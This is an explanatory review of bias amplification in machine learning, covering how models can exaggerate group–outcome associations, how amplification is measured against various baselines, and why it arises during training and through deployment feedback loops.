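# Bias amplification in machine learning, during training and after deployment, with social media as a case

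## What is bias amplification, and when can it happen?

Bias amplification is the tendency of a machine-learning system to associate a group of people with an outcome more strongly than its data does. For example, software trained on photographs in which women cook more often than men may exaggerate that difference in its labels. The term dates from 2017, when researchers applied it to programs that recognise what is happening in a picture (Dehdashtian, He and colleagues, *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision*, 2024).

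"Bias" has several senses in this literature. The sense relevant to amplification is an association between a group and an outcome, or a gap in error rates between groups. Whether such a bias is unfair is a separate judgement, and bias and unfairness occur without each other more often than one might expect.

### A screening tool and its records

Suppose a firm has files on 2,000 past applicants, half men and half women. Each file lists a test score, years of experience, any gap in employment, and the recruiter's decision to hire or reject. The firm wants to use these files as training data for software that will sort new applicants in the same way. The answer the software must predict (hire or reject) is the class, and the category an applicant belongs to (man or woman) is the group. Groups need not be social categories. In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten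 and colleagues (2022) inverted some of the images in standard datasets and treated the inverted and unaltered images as two groups. This let them control exactly how strongly group and class were correlated.

The model is the formula that turns a file into a prediction. A simple model multiplies each entry by a number, called a parameter, adds up the results and recommends anyone whose total exceeds a cutoff. A screening tool might have a handful of parameters, while a large language model has billions. Training sets the parameters automatically, starting from arbitrary values. It runs the files through the formula and computes the loss, a single number that measures how far the predictions fall from the recruiters' decisions. Gradient descent then calculates whether slightly raising or lowering each parameter would reduce the loss, and moves all the parameters a small step in the direction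 that does so. A training run repeats this process many times, and one full pass through the files is called an epoch.

The loss counts errors in the same way for every file, whichever group it comes from. In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) write the loss as the sum of two parts, one from the majority (the group that supplies most of the data) and one from the minority. If 900 of every 1,000 files came from men, and the errors were of similar size, men would account for nine tenths of the loss. A training step that improved the predictions for men but made those for women somewhat worse would then usually reduce the total loss.

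Deleting the gender column does not remove all information about gender, because other columns contain some of it. *Fairness and Machine Learning*, a textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, gives the example of the age at which someone began programming, which is relevant to a programming job but also correlates with gender. The book's toy hiring model uses only college grades and interview scores, but it still selects one group more often than the other because the job-performance ratings it is trained to predict are lower for the group it selects less often.

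### Copying, amplifying and creating

Suppose the recruiters hired 30% of the men and 20% of the women, and the firm now runs its tool on new applicants who resemble the old ones. The first three rows below show what might happen. The last row is for a different hypothetical firm, whose recruiters hired men and women at the same rate.

| What the tool does | Hired in the record (men, women) | Recommended by the tool (men, women) | Gap in the record | Gap in the tool |
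|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the bias | 30%, 20% | 30%, 20% | 10 points | 10 points |
| Amplifies it | 30%, 20% | 35%, 15% | 10 points | 20 points |
| Dampens it | 30%, 20% | 27%, 23% | 10 points | 4 points |
| Creates one | 25%, 25% | 30%, 20% | none | 10 points |

*BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), a study of automated scoring for students learning English, defines amplification as the disparity in the model minus the disparity in the data. By this definition, amplification is zero for the copying tool and 10 points for the amplifying tool.

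A model can exaggerate the disparities in its training data, even though training rewards it for matching that data. Barocas and colleagues write that, without some intervention, a model should reflect the disparities it was given. In an example from *Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021), a set of 80 photographs shows 40 women, 30 of them painting, and 40 men, 10 of them painting. A classifier that can detect only the person's gender, and always gives the likelier answer, will label every woman as painting and no man as painting. This turns a split of 75% against 25% into 100% against 0%, yet the classifier is right 60 times out of 80, which is the best that any rule based on gender alone can do. Real classifiers can use the rest of the picture, so the effect is milder, but the example shows that exaggerating a disparity is compatible with pursuing accuracy.

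Hall and colleagues found that, on a collection of clothing pictures, some of them inverted, their models amplified bias whenever group and class were partly linked. The models did not amplify bias when there was no link or when the link was total, since a perfect association cannot get stronger.

A model can develop a bias even when its training data is balanced, if bias includes gaps in accuracy. In *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, Bell and Sagun (2022) trained an image model to guess people's ages from their faces. They gave it the same number of faces for each racial label and matched the ages across labels, so that race carried no information about age. The model was still least accurate on faces that annotators had labelled Black. Bell and Sagun also trained a separate model on each group to see how hard each was by itself. In all but one comparison, the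 accuracy gap between Black-labelled faces and another group was wider when one model was trained on all the groups than when each group had its own model.

That second comparison uses a different baseline. It tests whether training on the groups together makes the gap worse than training on them separately, rather than whether the model exceeds an association in the data. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) uses the same baseline and shows mathematically, for a simplified kind of model, that joint training can widen the gap even when the groups are equal in size. The word "creating" needs some care because, although the balanced data contained no link between race and age, one group's examples may well have been harder for that particular model.

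Language models may amplify bias in a different way. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) points to their preference for text written by language models over text written by people, which is unlikely to come from the training data. Bias can also depend on more than a model's parameters. Image generators build a picture over many steps, and *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) reports that changing the settings of that process can raise or lower the bias of the results without retraining. The same trained model may therefore copy the bias in its training data under one setting and amplify it under another.

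### Why zero amplification is not fairness

A 2016 investigation of Amazon's free same-day delivery found that in many US cities, white people were more than twice as likely as Black people to live in a neighbourhood that qualified. Barocas and colleagues remark that people would have objected less if the system had instead favoured postcodes ending in an odd digit. Both patterns are associations between a group and an outcome, but the racial one is troubling because of the history of segregation behind it and because it could add to that segregation. Amazon's defence that it had considered cost and efficiency rather than race is an argument that the disparity was justified, and does not bear on whether it existed.

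A system can be unfair in several ways. It can make more errors for some groups than others. The screening tool, for example, might turn away qualified women more often than qualified men. A system can also allocate opportunities such as jobs or loans unequally. In *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) follow earlier work in calling this allocative harm. They distinguish it from representational harm, in which a system stigmatises or stereotypes a group without necessarily withholding anything. For example, when Barocas and colleagues used software to translate English sentences about occupations into Turkish, which has no gendered pronouns, and back into English, the results contained stereotyped pronouns.

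A tool can avoid one of these forms of bias and still show another. Dehdashtian and colleagues describe one standard that requires the same acceptance rate for every group, and another that requires the same acceptance rate only among the eligible members of each group. If eligibility rates differ between the groups in the data, a tool that meets the second standard can fail the first.

Amplification differs from all of these. It is a comparison with a baseline, and matching an unjust baseline does not make a tool fair. The copying tool in the table amplifies nothing, but if the recruiters' ten-point gap came from prejudice, the tool will apply that prejudice to every new applicant. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) places Amazon's hiring tool, a well-known case from 2018, under this heading because its data accurately recorded an unjust world.

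COMPAS is a program that scores defendants on how likely they are to reoffend. Wang and Russakovsky measured its bias amplification for two racial groups at a range of cutoffs for "high risk" and found it close to zero at almost all of them. Yet at every realistic cutoff, the groups differed greatly in false positives, meaning people who were rated high-risk but did not reoffend. Suresh and Guttag note that Black defendants had the higher false positive rate. They also point out that such programs use arrests as a stand-in for crime, and that police patrol minority communities more heavily, so the same conduct leads to more arrests there. A model could match the arrest records exactly and still misjudge who is likely to commit a crime.

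*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) goes further and argues that any model that maximises accuracy on a biased outcome such as rearrest will be more biased than its data, because it uses traits that correlate with being Black to predict risk. This mechanism is plausible, but the claim that it always amplifies bias fits poorly with the near-zero figure for COMPAS. The two works may be measuring different quantities, however.

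The distinction also affects which remedy works. Suresh and Guttag imagine two colleagues whose models both work poorly for women. One model misses heart attacks, and adding more records of female patients helps. The other rates job candidates from human assessments, and adding more women doesn't help, because the new records have the same skewed ratings. A model can also amplify an association that harms nobody, as Hall and colleagues' models did with inverted pictures of clothes.

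### Three routes

Amplification can arise within a single training run, in which a model learns its parameters from a fixed set of data and its predictions don't feed back into that data. The painting example is one such case. Bachoc and colleagues found another, in which training tends to produce a model that fits the majority first, and only later one that reflects what is distinctive about the minority.

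Language models are trained in stages. Pre-training adjusts the model's parameters so that it predicts large amounts of text, one fragment at a time. Post-training then shapes its behaviour with example answers, people's preferences between answers, or rewards for doing a task well. Each stage has its own data and measure of success, so a bias could in principle enter or grow at either.

A bias can also grow across generations of models when one model's output becomes training data for the next. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a small language model on 27,752 human-written biographies covering 28 professions. In one version of the experiment, they then gave the model the opening of each biography, had it write the rest, trained it further on the results and repeated the process. After one round, the gap between the model's accuracy at identifying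 men's and women's occupations was already wider than after training on the human text alone. This cycle can also arise unplanned on the open web, where machine-written pages mix with human ones and developers collect both.

The last way bias can be amplified is through a system's use, because its decisions help determine the data for its next round of training. In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) observe that a hiring algorithm learns only about the people the firm hired. If it wrongly rejects good candidates from one group, later data won't correct the error. The data can also change because people stop using a system. Speech-recognition products have worked less well for non-native speakers, and if those speakers give up on a product, its new data will come increasingly from native speakers. Pagan and colleagues conclude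 that such feedback loops can perpetuate a bias, reinforce it or even reduce it.

In practice, these routes can combine. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* describes hiring experiments in which people working with a moderately biased system mirrored its racial preferences almost exactly. It argues that such decisions enter the text and feedback used to train the next model, so biases compound with each generation. The compounding is an inference from the experiments, not a result of them, and it can't be taken for granted because some feedback loops reduce bias.

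Social media is a useful place to study how bias can be amplified after deployment. Its feeds depend on recommender systems, software that chooses and orders items for each user, usually by predicting how that user will respond. A common method is engagement ranking, which orders posts by the predicted chance of clicks, replies, shares or viewing time. Companies continually retrain these systems on user behaviour that the systems have already influenced, which makes the data hard to interpret. As Barocas and colleagues point out, someone may click on the first result in a list because it is relevant or merely because it is first. Viewing time is also ambiguous, according to Pagan and colleagues, because it depends on what the system showed, even if the user's interests have not changed. Sometimes the system also changes what users think. A reader's opinion on a political issue can shift with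 the articles the system promotes, and the next round of training will then treat the new opinion as if the system had not influenced it.

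## How is amplification measured, and when does the measure mislead?

A poorly chosen baseline can exaggerate amplification or hide it. *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) proposed the first measure of amplification, which uses the training data as its baseline. Later measures are mostly attempts to fix its faults.

### The original measure and correction

Zhao and colleagues worked with two collections of photographs. imSitu labels each picture with an activity and with who or what plays each role in it, such as a woman as the person cooking. MS-COCO labels objects, and the researchers took the gender of the people from the captions. In both cases the model had to predict gender together with the activity or objects. The bias score of an output o for a group g is:

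b(o, g) = c(o, g) / Σ c(o, g′)

Here c(o, g) is the number of images that show output o with group g, and the sum runs over every group g′. With two groups, b(cooking, woman) is the share of cooking images in which the cook is a woman. If the score is above one half, cooking leans towards women. The researchers computed the score from the labels of the training images, and again from the model's predictions on new images of the same kind. Amplification is the rise from the first score to the second. To get the mean, they added up the changes for every output-group pair that scored above one half in the training data and divided by the number of outputs.

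Men were the cooks in 33% of the training images of cooking but in 16% of the model's predictions. Amplification averaged 5.0 percentage points for activities and 3.6 for objects. It was larger where the training data was already lopsided, averaging 7.2 points for activities and 8.1 for objects among outputs with a training score above 0.7. But fewer than half of the activities showed any amplification.

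Zhao and colleagues' correction changes how the model selects labels, without retraining it. Normally the model gives each image the combination of labels with the highest score. The correction also requires the gender ratio for each activity, across the whole set of images, to stay within 0.05 of the ratio in the training data. The algorithm labels all the images, finds the activities that break this constraint, penalises the labels responsible and repeats the process for up to 100 rounds. On the test images, this cut mean amplification by 40.5% for activities (from 0.042 to 0.025) and by 47.5% for objects (from 0.040 to 0.021), with almost no loss of accuracy. For cooking, the share of men rose only from 16% to 20%. The method needs a large batch of images, because a single image has no gender ratio, and it treats the ratio in the training data as the right target.

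### Separating the two directions

Wang and Russakovsky showed that the 2017 measure can give the wrong sign when one group is much larger than the other. The table below uses counts from one of their examples, with ovens and genders added as labels.

| | Oven | No oven | Share with an oven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 30 | 60 | 33% |
| Women | 20 | 10 | 67% |

Suppose a model recognises everyone's gender correctly, but predicts an oven in every picture of a woman and in no picture of a man. Ovens actually appear in 67% of the pictures of women and 33% of the pictures of men, so the model has amplified the bias by predicting 100% and 0%. But men appear in 30 of the 50 pictures that contain ovens, so b(oven, man) is 0.6, and the 2017 measure treats ovens as leaning male. Men appear in none of the pictures where the model predicts an oven, so the measure gives 0 − 0.6 = −0.6, a large reduction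 in bias.

Something similar happened with MS-COCO, a real dataset with about 2.5 times as many men as women. Men appear in 56% of its oven pictures, even though a larger share of the pictures of women include ovens. The model predicted too few men with ovens, which scored −0.10 on the 2017 measure. The measure also includes only the groups that an output is biased towards. If an output is biased towards one of three groups, a model can exaggerate the difference between the other two and still score zero.

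Wang and Russakovsky's directional measure, in the same notation, is:

BiasAmp = (1/n) Σ [ y·Δ + (1 − y)·(−Δ) ]

The sum runs over every pair of a group g and an output o, and n is the number of pairs. The switch y is 1 if the two occur together more often than chance would predict, meaning that P(g and o) is greater than P(g) × P(o), and 0 otherwise. Δ is the change between the data and the predictions. When y is 0 the formula reverses the sign of Δ, so that making a rare combination even rarer also counts as amplification. There are two versions of Δ:

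- From group to output, Δ is the probability that the model predicts o for members of g, minus the true frequency of o among them.
- From output to group, Δ is the probability that the model predicts g when o is present, minus the true frequency of g in those cases.

In the oven example, men and ovens would appear together in 31% of the pictures by chance (0.75 × 0.417), but they actually do in 25%, so y is 0 for men. For women, the figures are 10% by chance and 17% in fact, so y is 1. The oven rate for women rises from 20/30 to 30/30, so Δ is 0.333. The rate for men falls from 30/90 to zero, so Δ is −0.333, which counts as +0.333 in the formula because y is 0. The average over the two pairs is 0.333. In the direction from output to group, the result is zero because the model always identifies gender correctly.

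Measuring the two directions separately can show which predictions cause the amplification. Zhao and colleagues had found that the share of men among people with keyboards rose from 70% in the data to 83% in the predictions. The model predicted keyboards for men less often than it should have (0.20% of the time, against a true rate of 0.32%), but it labeled 78% of the people in keyboard pictures as men, when 70% were. The amplification therefore came from the gender predictions. Wang and Russakovsky point out that few applications need to predict gender, and dropping that task removes this kind of amplification.

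Wang and Russakovsky also masked the people in the pictures. The 2017 measure rose from 0.010 to 0.019, as if removing the visual signs of gender had made the bias worse. The directional measure showed that gender had less influence on the predicted objects, while objects had more influence on the predicted gender, because the model had few other cues to gender. Scores like these vary considerably between training runs that reach the same accuracy, so small differences need error bars. Wang and Russakovsky found no error bars in 25 of 48 recent fairness papers.

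### Why balanced data needs another measure

Both measures depend on an association already present in the labels. If exactly half the cooking pictures show women, the 2017 measure leaves out cooking. The directional measure adds up the changes for men and women, which may be equal and opposite and so cancel out. *DPA* (Tokas, Nair and Kerner, 2024) gives the example of a balanced set of cooking pictures in which most of the women wear hairnets and most of the men don't, but the hairnets aren't labelled. A model could learn to connect hairnets, cooking and women, and both measures could still give zero.

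In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) avoided this problem by measuring how predictable gender is. They trained a program, called the attacker, to guess the gender of the person in a picture from the object labels alone. On MS-COCO it was right 67.7% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Another attacker, trained on the outputs of an object-recognition model that had not been trained to predict gender, was right 70.5% of the time.

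The model makes mistakes, and random mistakes should make gender harder to guess. To allow for this, Wang and colleagues flipped true labels at random until they were as inaccurate as the model's. The attacker's success at guessing gender from the true labels fell to 60.5% after this adjustment, so the amplification was 9.9 points. They repeated the test on a subset in which each object appeared equally often with men and women. The attacker now guessed gender correctly 52.9% of the time from the adjusted labels, little better than chance, but 63.2% of the time from the model's outputs. The amplification was 10.4 points, so balancing the data had not reduced it.

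Their explanation resembles the hairnet example. If children appear more often with women and also appear in cooking scenes, a model may use the children as evidence of cooking. But part of the gap may arise because the attacker on the data received only yes-or-no labels, while the attacker on the model received the model's raw numerical scores, which carry more information.

This measure, known as leakage, cannot tell the two directions apart. Directional predictability amplification, the measure that Tokas and colleagues propose, can. To test the direction from group to output, an attacker receives each person's true gender and tries to predict the true labels. A second attacker receives the same information and tries to predict the model's labels. For the opposite direction, the attackers receive the true labels and try to predict first the true gender and then the model's guess at it.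 The score is:

DPA = (M − D) / (M + D)

D is the attacker's success on the data and M its success on the model's predictions, after the same adjustment for accuracy. Dividing by their sum keeps the score between −1 and 1, and gives more weight to an increase when the data had little bias. A rise from 0.90 to 0.95 scores about 0.03, and a rise from 0 to 0.05 scores 1. But a rise from 0 to 0.95 also scores 1, so the score is a poor measure of the size of the model's bias when the data had none.

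Tokas and colleagues tested their measure by gradually hiding the people in MS-COCO pictures, so that the models had to rely increasingly on objects to guess gender. On unbalanced data, both their measure and Wang and Russakovsky's tracked this growing reliance, but only Tokas and colleagues' measure did so on balanced data.

### How the decision rule can amplify on its own

Suppose a model has correctly learned that 67% of the people cooking in its data are women, and it has to label a picture in which the cook's face and body are hidden. It assigns a probability of 67% to "woman". If it always outputs the more likely label, it will output "woman" for every such picture, raising the share from 67% to 100%. If it instead draws the label at random according to the probabilities, with the same parameters, it will output "woman" 67% of the time and not amplify the bias. The first rule is right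 67% of the time and the second only 56% (0.67² + 0.33²), so the more accurate rule amplifies the bias, as in the earlier painting example.

Wang and Russakovsky noticed that the original study's object model labelled 75.6% of people as men, when the true figure was 71.2%. When they raised the cutoff for "man" until the totals matched, mean amplification by the 2017 measure dropped from 0.040 to 0.001 without any retraining. This was a far bigger improvement than the constraint method had achieved. Most of the amplification on that task therefore seems to have come from the cutoff.

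Language models usually draw each word or word fragment at random, using probabilities that a setting called temperature can adjust. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures favour the likelier option by raising each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature and rescaling the results. A choice of 67% against 33% becomes about 80% against 20% at a temperature of 0.5, and 97% against 3% at 0.2. Anyone comparing a model's outputs with its training data therefore has to check whether the result depends on the temperature.

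### Prompts that differ from the training data

A model can also seem to amplify bias because researchers compare its outputs with the wrong part of its training data. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make pictures of people in 62 occupations, with prompts such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They compared the share of women in these pictures with the share in training images whose captions named the occupation. They measured amplification as how much further the generated images were from an even gender split than the training images were. It averaged 12.57 percentage points.

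The captions, however, differed from the prompts. More than half of them mentioned gender, which people tend to do when it is unexpected. Captions gave the person's gender for 68% of the pictures of female mechanics, against 30% of those of male mechanics. Of the training images of engineers, 25% showed women, compared with only 10% of the generated ones. But the prompts didn't mention gender, and among the training images of engineers whose captions didn't either, 10% showed women too. The meaning of a word could also differ. "President" in a caption might refer to the head of a company or a local association, but the generator mostly drew heads of state.

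Seshadri and colleagues then made the two sides more alike, step by step.

| What they compared | Apparent amplification (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Standard prompts with all captions naming the occupation | 12.57 |
| Standard prompts with captions that don't mention gender | 8.66 |
| Standard prompts with the captions closest in wording | 6.76 |
| Standard prompts with captions that meet both conditions | 4.35 |
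| Prompts copied word for word from the captions | 0.68 |

The last figure somewhat understates the model's amplification, because many of the copied captions specify the gender and the model only has to follow them. For copied captions that don't mention gender, amplification was 2.05 points, which is still small. A user who types "engineer" still gets only one woman in ten. But these results suggest that the model had mostly learned what its data contained for short, vague captions, so the fix may be to change the captions rather than the training method.

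### What recent claims use as their baseline

Changing the baseline can reverse a result. Wang and Russakovsky had a language model called FitBERT fill in missing pronouns in sentences about occupations. For the same outputs, amplification from occupation to pronoun was 0.137 if the baseline was an equal split between "he" and "she", and 0.037 if it was the text of Wikipedia, which was part of the model's training data. With US employment statistics as the baseline, it was −0.125, so the model appeared to reduce bias.

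Several recent claims about language models look different once one checks the baseline. In August 2026, the University of Washington (2026) publicised research on children's stories and quoted its senior author, Melanie Walsh, saying AI models were "amplifying our human biases". The study, *Neutrality Bites* (Finkley, Li and Walsh, 2026), had six models continue a story about a talking animal of unstated gender, 23,800 times in all. Its human baseline came from an earlier survey in which 1,327 people had continued almost the same story, always with the animal going to a river. The last column below is calculated from the study's figures.

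| Who wrote the stories | Masculine | Feminine | Neutral or no pronoun | Masculine share of gendered animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (river) | 39.8% | 13.4% | 46.7% | 75% |
| Models (river) | 31.6% | 2.8% | 65.6% | 92% |
| Models (all four settings) | 40.6% | 2.2% | 57.2% | 95% |

In the like-for-like comparison, the models wrote fewer masculine animals than people did and almost no feminine ones. The feminine share fell whether or not neutral animals are included in the total, but the masculine share fell by 8 percentage points with them included and rose by 17 with them left out. Whether the models amplified a masculine bias therefore depends on which total is used.

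The study does well on two of the tests above. People and models received nearly the same prompt, and changing the temperature between 0.5 and 1.25 made little difference. However, the survey respondents were readers of an online magazine and may not write like the general population. *'Virtually Absent'* (Nield, 2026), a news report on the study, adds a second baseline of 300 popular children's books, in which male animals appeared about twice as often as female ones. Nobody has shown that these books match the models' training data either. Olmo 3, whose training data is public, would allow a direct check. It gave 11.5% of its animals masculine pronouns and 3.2% feminine ones, a masculine share of 78% among gendered animals, which is close to the human figure. Walsh suspects that companies have steered their models towards neutral language. If so, the missing female characters may result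 from an attempt to remove bias, rather than from a model amplifying bias in its training data.

Other work takes the population as its baseline. In *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines*, Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) had six models fill in a personality questionnaire about a newly hired candidate, knowing only the candidate's sex. When Claude answered in Korean, the gap between women and men in emotionality was 2.04 standard deviations. When Koreans described themselves, it was 0.41, about a fifth as large. Choi and colleagues warn that guessing about a stranger is different from describing oneself. Measuring the gap in standard deviations may also inflate the ratio. If repeated answers from one model vary less than answers from thousands of people, the same gap in points becomes a larger number of standard deviations. In ten of the 24 combinations of model and language, however,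 the gap was smaller than in any of the 48 countries surveyed.

A few studies compare language models with their training data. *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) examined the first OLMo model and its pre-training text for 220 occupations. Women were rarer in the text than in the US workforce, and slightly rarer still in the model's outputs, whatever the sampling settings. The model would therefore seem to amplify bias more when compared with the workforce than when compared with its training data. Even the smaller figure may be too high, for the reason Seshadri and colleagues found with images. The prompts were neutral openings such as "On a typical day", whereas the training text came from all over the web and may mention gender for reasons that don't apply to the prompts.

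Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, got a different result with OLMo 3. When asked to invent workers, the model made them women at a higher rate than women's share of US employment in the same jobs, except in the most male-dominated ones. The examples used to fine-tune it contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones, and most of the occupations studied leaned male in those examples. The model had therefore not simply exaggerated its fine-tuning data, though the skew may have come from pre-training, since it already leaned female before fine-tuning. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) likewise reports that speech-translation models did not follow the gender patterns of their training data term by term.

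These mixed results are hard to reconcile with the sweeping claims in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, a 2026 commentary. It claims that language models are "not just mirrors but amplifiers", and that studies typically find their biases exaggerated relative to both the training data and the people who wrote it. The comparison with people has some support, such as work in which models judged speakers of African American English by stereotypes more negative than any that people now openly express. The comparison with training data has much weaker support. One of the five works cited for it concerns image generators and, according to Seshadri and colleagues, uses real-world statistics as its baseline. The commentary acknowledges that nearly all the research it covers came from outsiders without access to the models' training data, and it asks companies to disclose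 their data sources.

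## Why does training exaggerate a pattern, and does the bias grow as training proceeds?

Whether bias grows during training depends on the data, the size of the model and what the researchers counted as bias. In several experiments it was strongest early in training and then declined, because a model learns easy signals and common cases before hard signals and rare cases. In others it kept growing, or shifted from one group to the other.

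Most of this evidence comes from small or simplified models. Their advantage is that researchers can set the strength of the bias in the data, so the baseline is not in dispute.

### Easy signals come first

Hall and colleagues used their inverted images to track amplification throughout training. They randomly split the 100 categories of CIFAR-100, a standard collection of tiny photographs, evenly into a positive and a negative class for a model to tell apart. They inverted 20% of the positive images and 80% of the negative ones. (In their notation, the bias setting ε is 0.3, and the two rates are 0.5 − ε and 0.5 + ε.) Inversion is therefore a good clue to the class in this data, although it has nothing to do with what a picture shows.

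The researchers trained 50 ResNet-110 models, which are image-recognition networks with 110 layers, for 500 epochs each. They scored the models on new images with the same bias, using Wang and Russakovsky's directional measure. Amplification was much stronger early in training than later. It fell gradually as accuracy improved, but rose slightly each time the schedule cut the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps. The last cut came after epoch 375, and amplification slowly rose again in the final stage.

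The early peak in amplification is likely because relying on inversion is the quickest way to reduce the loss. A rule based only on inversion would classify about 80% of these pictures correctly, but it would also turn an 80–20 split into 100–0, which scores 0.2 on the directional measure. Inversion is easy to detect, and a network that Hall and colleagues trained to do so was right 96% of the time on CIFAR-100. Recognising the members of fifty assorted categories is much harder. Early in training, the models did very well on pictures that fitted the usual pattern and very badly on the exceptions. They could improve on the exceptions only by using what the pictures showed, and as they did so, amplification fell.

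Hall and colleagues tested this explanation by swapping the roles of group and class. The models now had to predict whether a picture was inverted, while the object's category determined the group. The class was now easier to recognise than the group, and early in training the models showed less bias than the data. This reduction largely disappeared later, when the models began to use the objects as well. The association between group and class was as strong as before the swap, so the result is good evidence that their relative difficulty affects bias amplification.

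Another test varied the difficulty gradually by blending pairs of photographs, one of which determined the class and the other the group. When the class photograph was more visible, the models dampened the bias. As the group photograph became more visible, amplification increased and eventually became positive.

This is awkward for developers, who usually can't choose how easy it is to recognise someone's gender or race from the data. To find out how easy it is, they might have to build a model that predicts those attributes, which many would rather avoid.

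A model may also never learn more than the easy signal. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) studied a two-layer network trained on data in which every feature is +1 or −1. The correct label depends on whether the first two features differ, so neither predicts it alone. A third feature, the shortcut, usually matches the label but has no real connection with it. They proved that the network learns the shortcut first, and exponentially fast. Once the network confidently classifies the examples where the shortcut matches the label, those examples contribute little to further learning. If exceptions are rare, they also do little to move the network towards the correct rule.

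LaBonte and Muthukumar's main theorem covers an extreme case, in which the share of exceptions shrinks towards zero as the number of features grows. The network then gets nearly all the ordinary examples right and nearly all the exceptions wrong, even with enough data to learn the correct rule had there been no shortcut. When the share of exceptions stayed fixed, they found preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the correct rule, although it does not forget the shortcut. The decline that Hall and colleagues saw may therefore have depended on the large share of exceptions in their data, which was one fifth.

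### Model size, data and weak clues

Hall and colleagues also varied their models' capacity, or how complex a pattern the models can learn. They changed the number of layers (from 8 to 110), the width of the layers, and the strength of a penalty on large parameters. In each case, amplification was lowest at an intermediate capacity and higher on either side. They think small models amplify bias because they can learn only the easy signal. A large model can use both signals, and may combine information about the group with information about the class to make its predictions more confident.

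Accuracy, by contrast, kept rising with depth and width, so the most accurate model was not the one that amplified bias least. A penalty of 0.00019 gave the highest accuracy, while 0.00052 gave the least amplification. A developer who tunes a model for accuracy alone may therefore end up with some avoidable amplification.

A model's depth may matter separately from its number of parameters. *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* (2025) describes image generators trained on handwritten digits, 90% of them sixes and 10% nines. A generator with two encoding blocks (groups of layers that turn the image into more abstract features) roughly reproduced these proportions, while deeper ones produced an even larger share of sixes. A larger two-block generator, with almost as many parameters as a six-block one, behaved much like the smaller two-block generator, which suggests that depth caused the exaggeration,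 at least for these digits. However, this bias is the overproduction of a common category rather than a link between a group and an outcome.

Hall and colleagues tested how the amount of data affects amplification by training models on between 10% and 100% of the CIFAR-100 training images. They used more epochs for the smaller sets so that every model received the same number of updates. Amplification was low with very little data, rose with somewhat more, and then fell as the data increased further. They suspect that a model with very few examples memorises accidental details and misses the general association. The low amplification in that case is not an improvement, because accuracy was also at its lowest.

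They also considered overconfidence as a cause. A model is overconfident if, for example, fewer than 90% of the predictions it makes with 90% confidence are correct. Amplification rose with overconfidence among high-capacity models but fell as overconfidence rose among low-capacity ones. Shrinking the training set made models steadily more overconfident, but amplification first rose and then fell. Overconfidence may therefore contribute to amplification in high-capacity models, but it can't explain the whole pattern.

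Scarce data can also lead a model to rely too heavily on features that are only slightly informative. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (Leino, Black and colleagues, 2018) studied this in logistic regression, a model with one weight per feature, like the simple screening tool. The researchers created data with two equally common classes, each with one feature that predicted it well. Many other features all weakly favoured one of the two classes. The ideal model would give these weak features small weights and predict each class half the time. With few training examples, gradient descent made their weights too large. Because the weak features all favoured the same class, the errors added up, and the model predicted that class too often.

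The excess grew with the number of weak features and shrank as the training set grew from 100 to 1,000 examples. Other training methods produced less of it or produced it less consistently, which suggests gradient descent was at least partly responsible.

Leino and colleagues then removed the less influential features from trained models. One model, which labelled photographs of celebrities as attractive or not, had predicted one label 7.7 percentage points too often. Removing the features reduced the excess to 0.2 points and raised accuracy from 79.6% to 79.9%. But on a dataset called colon, the same method only reduced the excess from 23.1 to 22.6 points.

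Part of the excess may be impossible to remove without losing accuracy. Suppose three quarters of the examples belong to one class, and the class averages on the only feature differ by half a standard deviation. By Leino and colleagues' formula for such data, the most accurate rule predicts the common class about 99% of the time, just as the best guess in the painting example is nearly always the more common answer.

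Their measure compares how often a model predicts a class with how often that class occurs, without separating the results by group. Overweighted features would create a gap between groups only if they were more common in one group than in the other. For example, a screening tool that overweighted dozens of minor entries in a file could create such a gap if men's files contained more of those entries.

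### The majority comes before the minority

A model may learn common patterns before rare ones, even when they are equally hard to learn, because the few examples that contain a rare pattern account for little of the loss.

In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) showed this with four classes of handwritten digits, two with 100 training examples each and two with 10. Their network could tell the two common classes apart by step 40 of training, common classes from rare ones by step 150, and the two rare classes apart only at step 183. When they reweighted the loss so that an error on a rare example counted ten times as much as one on a common example, the network improved on all four classes together, and the results were balanced by step 70.

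In a simplified mathematical version of this experiment, the time needed to learn a distinction falls with the square root of the number of examples. If the common classes have ten times as many examples as the rare ones, the network learns to separate the common classes about three times as fast. Reweighting removes this difference in speed but doesn't change the final result, because a network with enough parameters to fit every example ends up fitting them all, whatever their weights. Earlier research had likewise found that reweighting often does little for rare classes if training continues until the model stops improving.

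Bachoc and colleagues give a more general account. They call a solution stereotypical if it fits only the majority's part of the loss, and representative if it fits the total. Their theorem states that, when the minority contributes little enough, every stereotypical solution has exactly one representative partner nearby, and vice versa. The distance between the two sets of parameters obeys

distance ≤ 4τ / δ

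Here τ is an upper limit on the minority's influence, measured by the slope and curvature of its part of the loss, and δ is the least curvature of the majority's part around its own solutions. A smaller minority lowers τ, and a majority loss that rises steeply around its minimum raises δ. Both changes bring the two solutions closer together.

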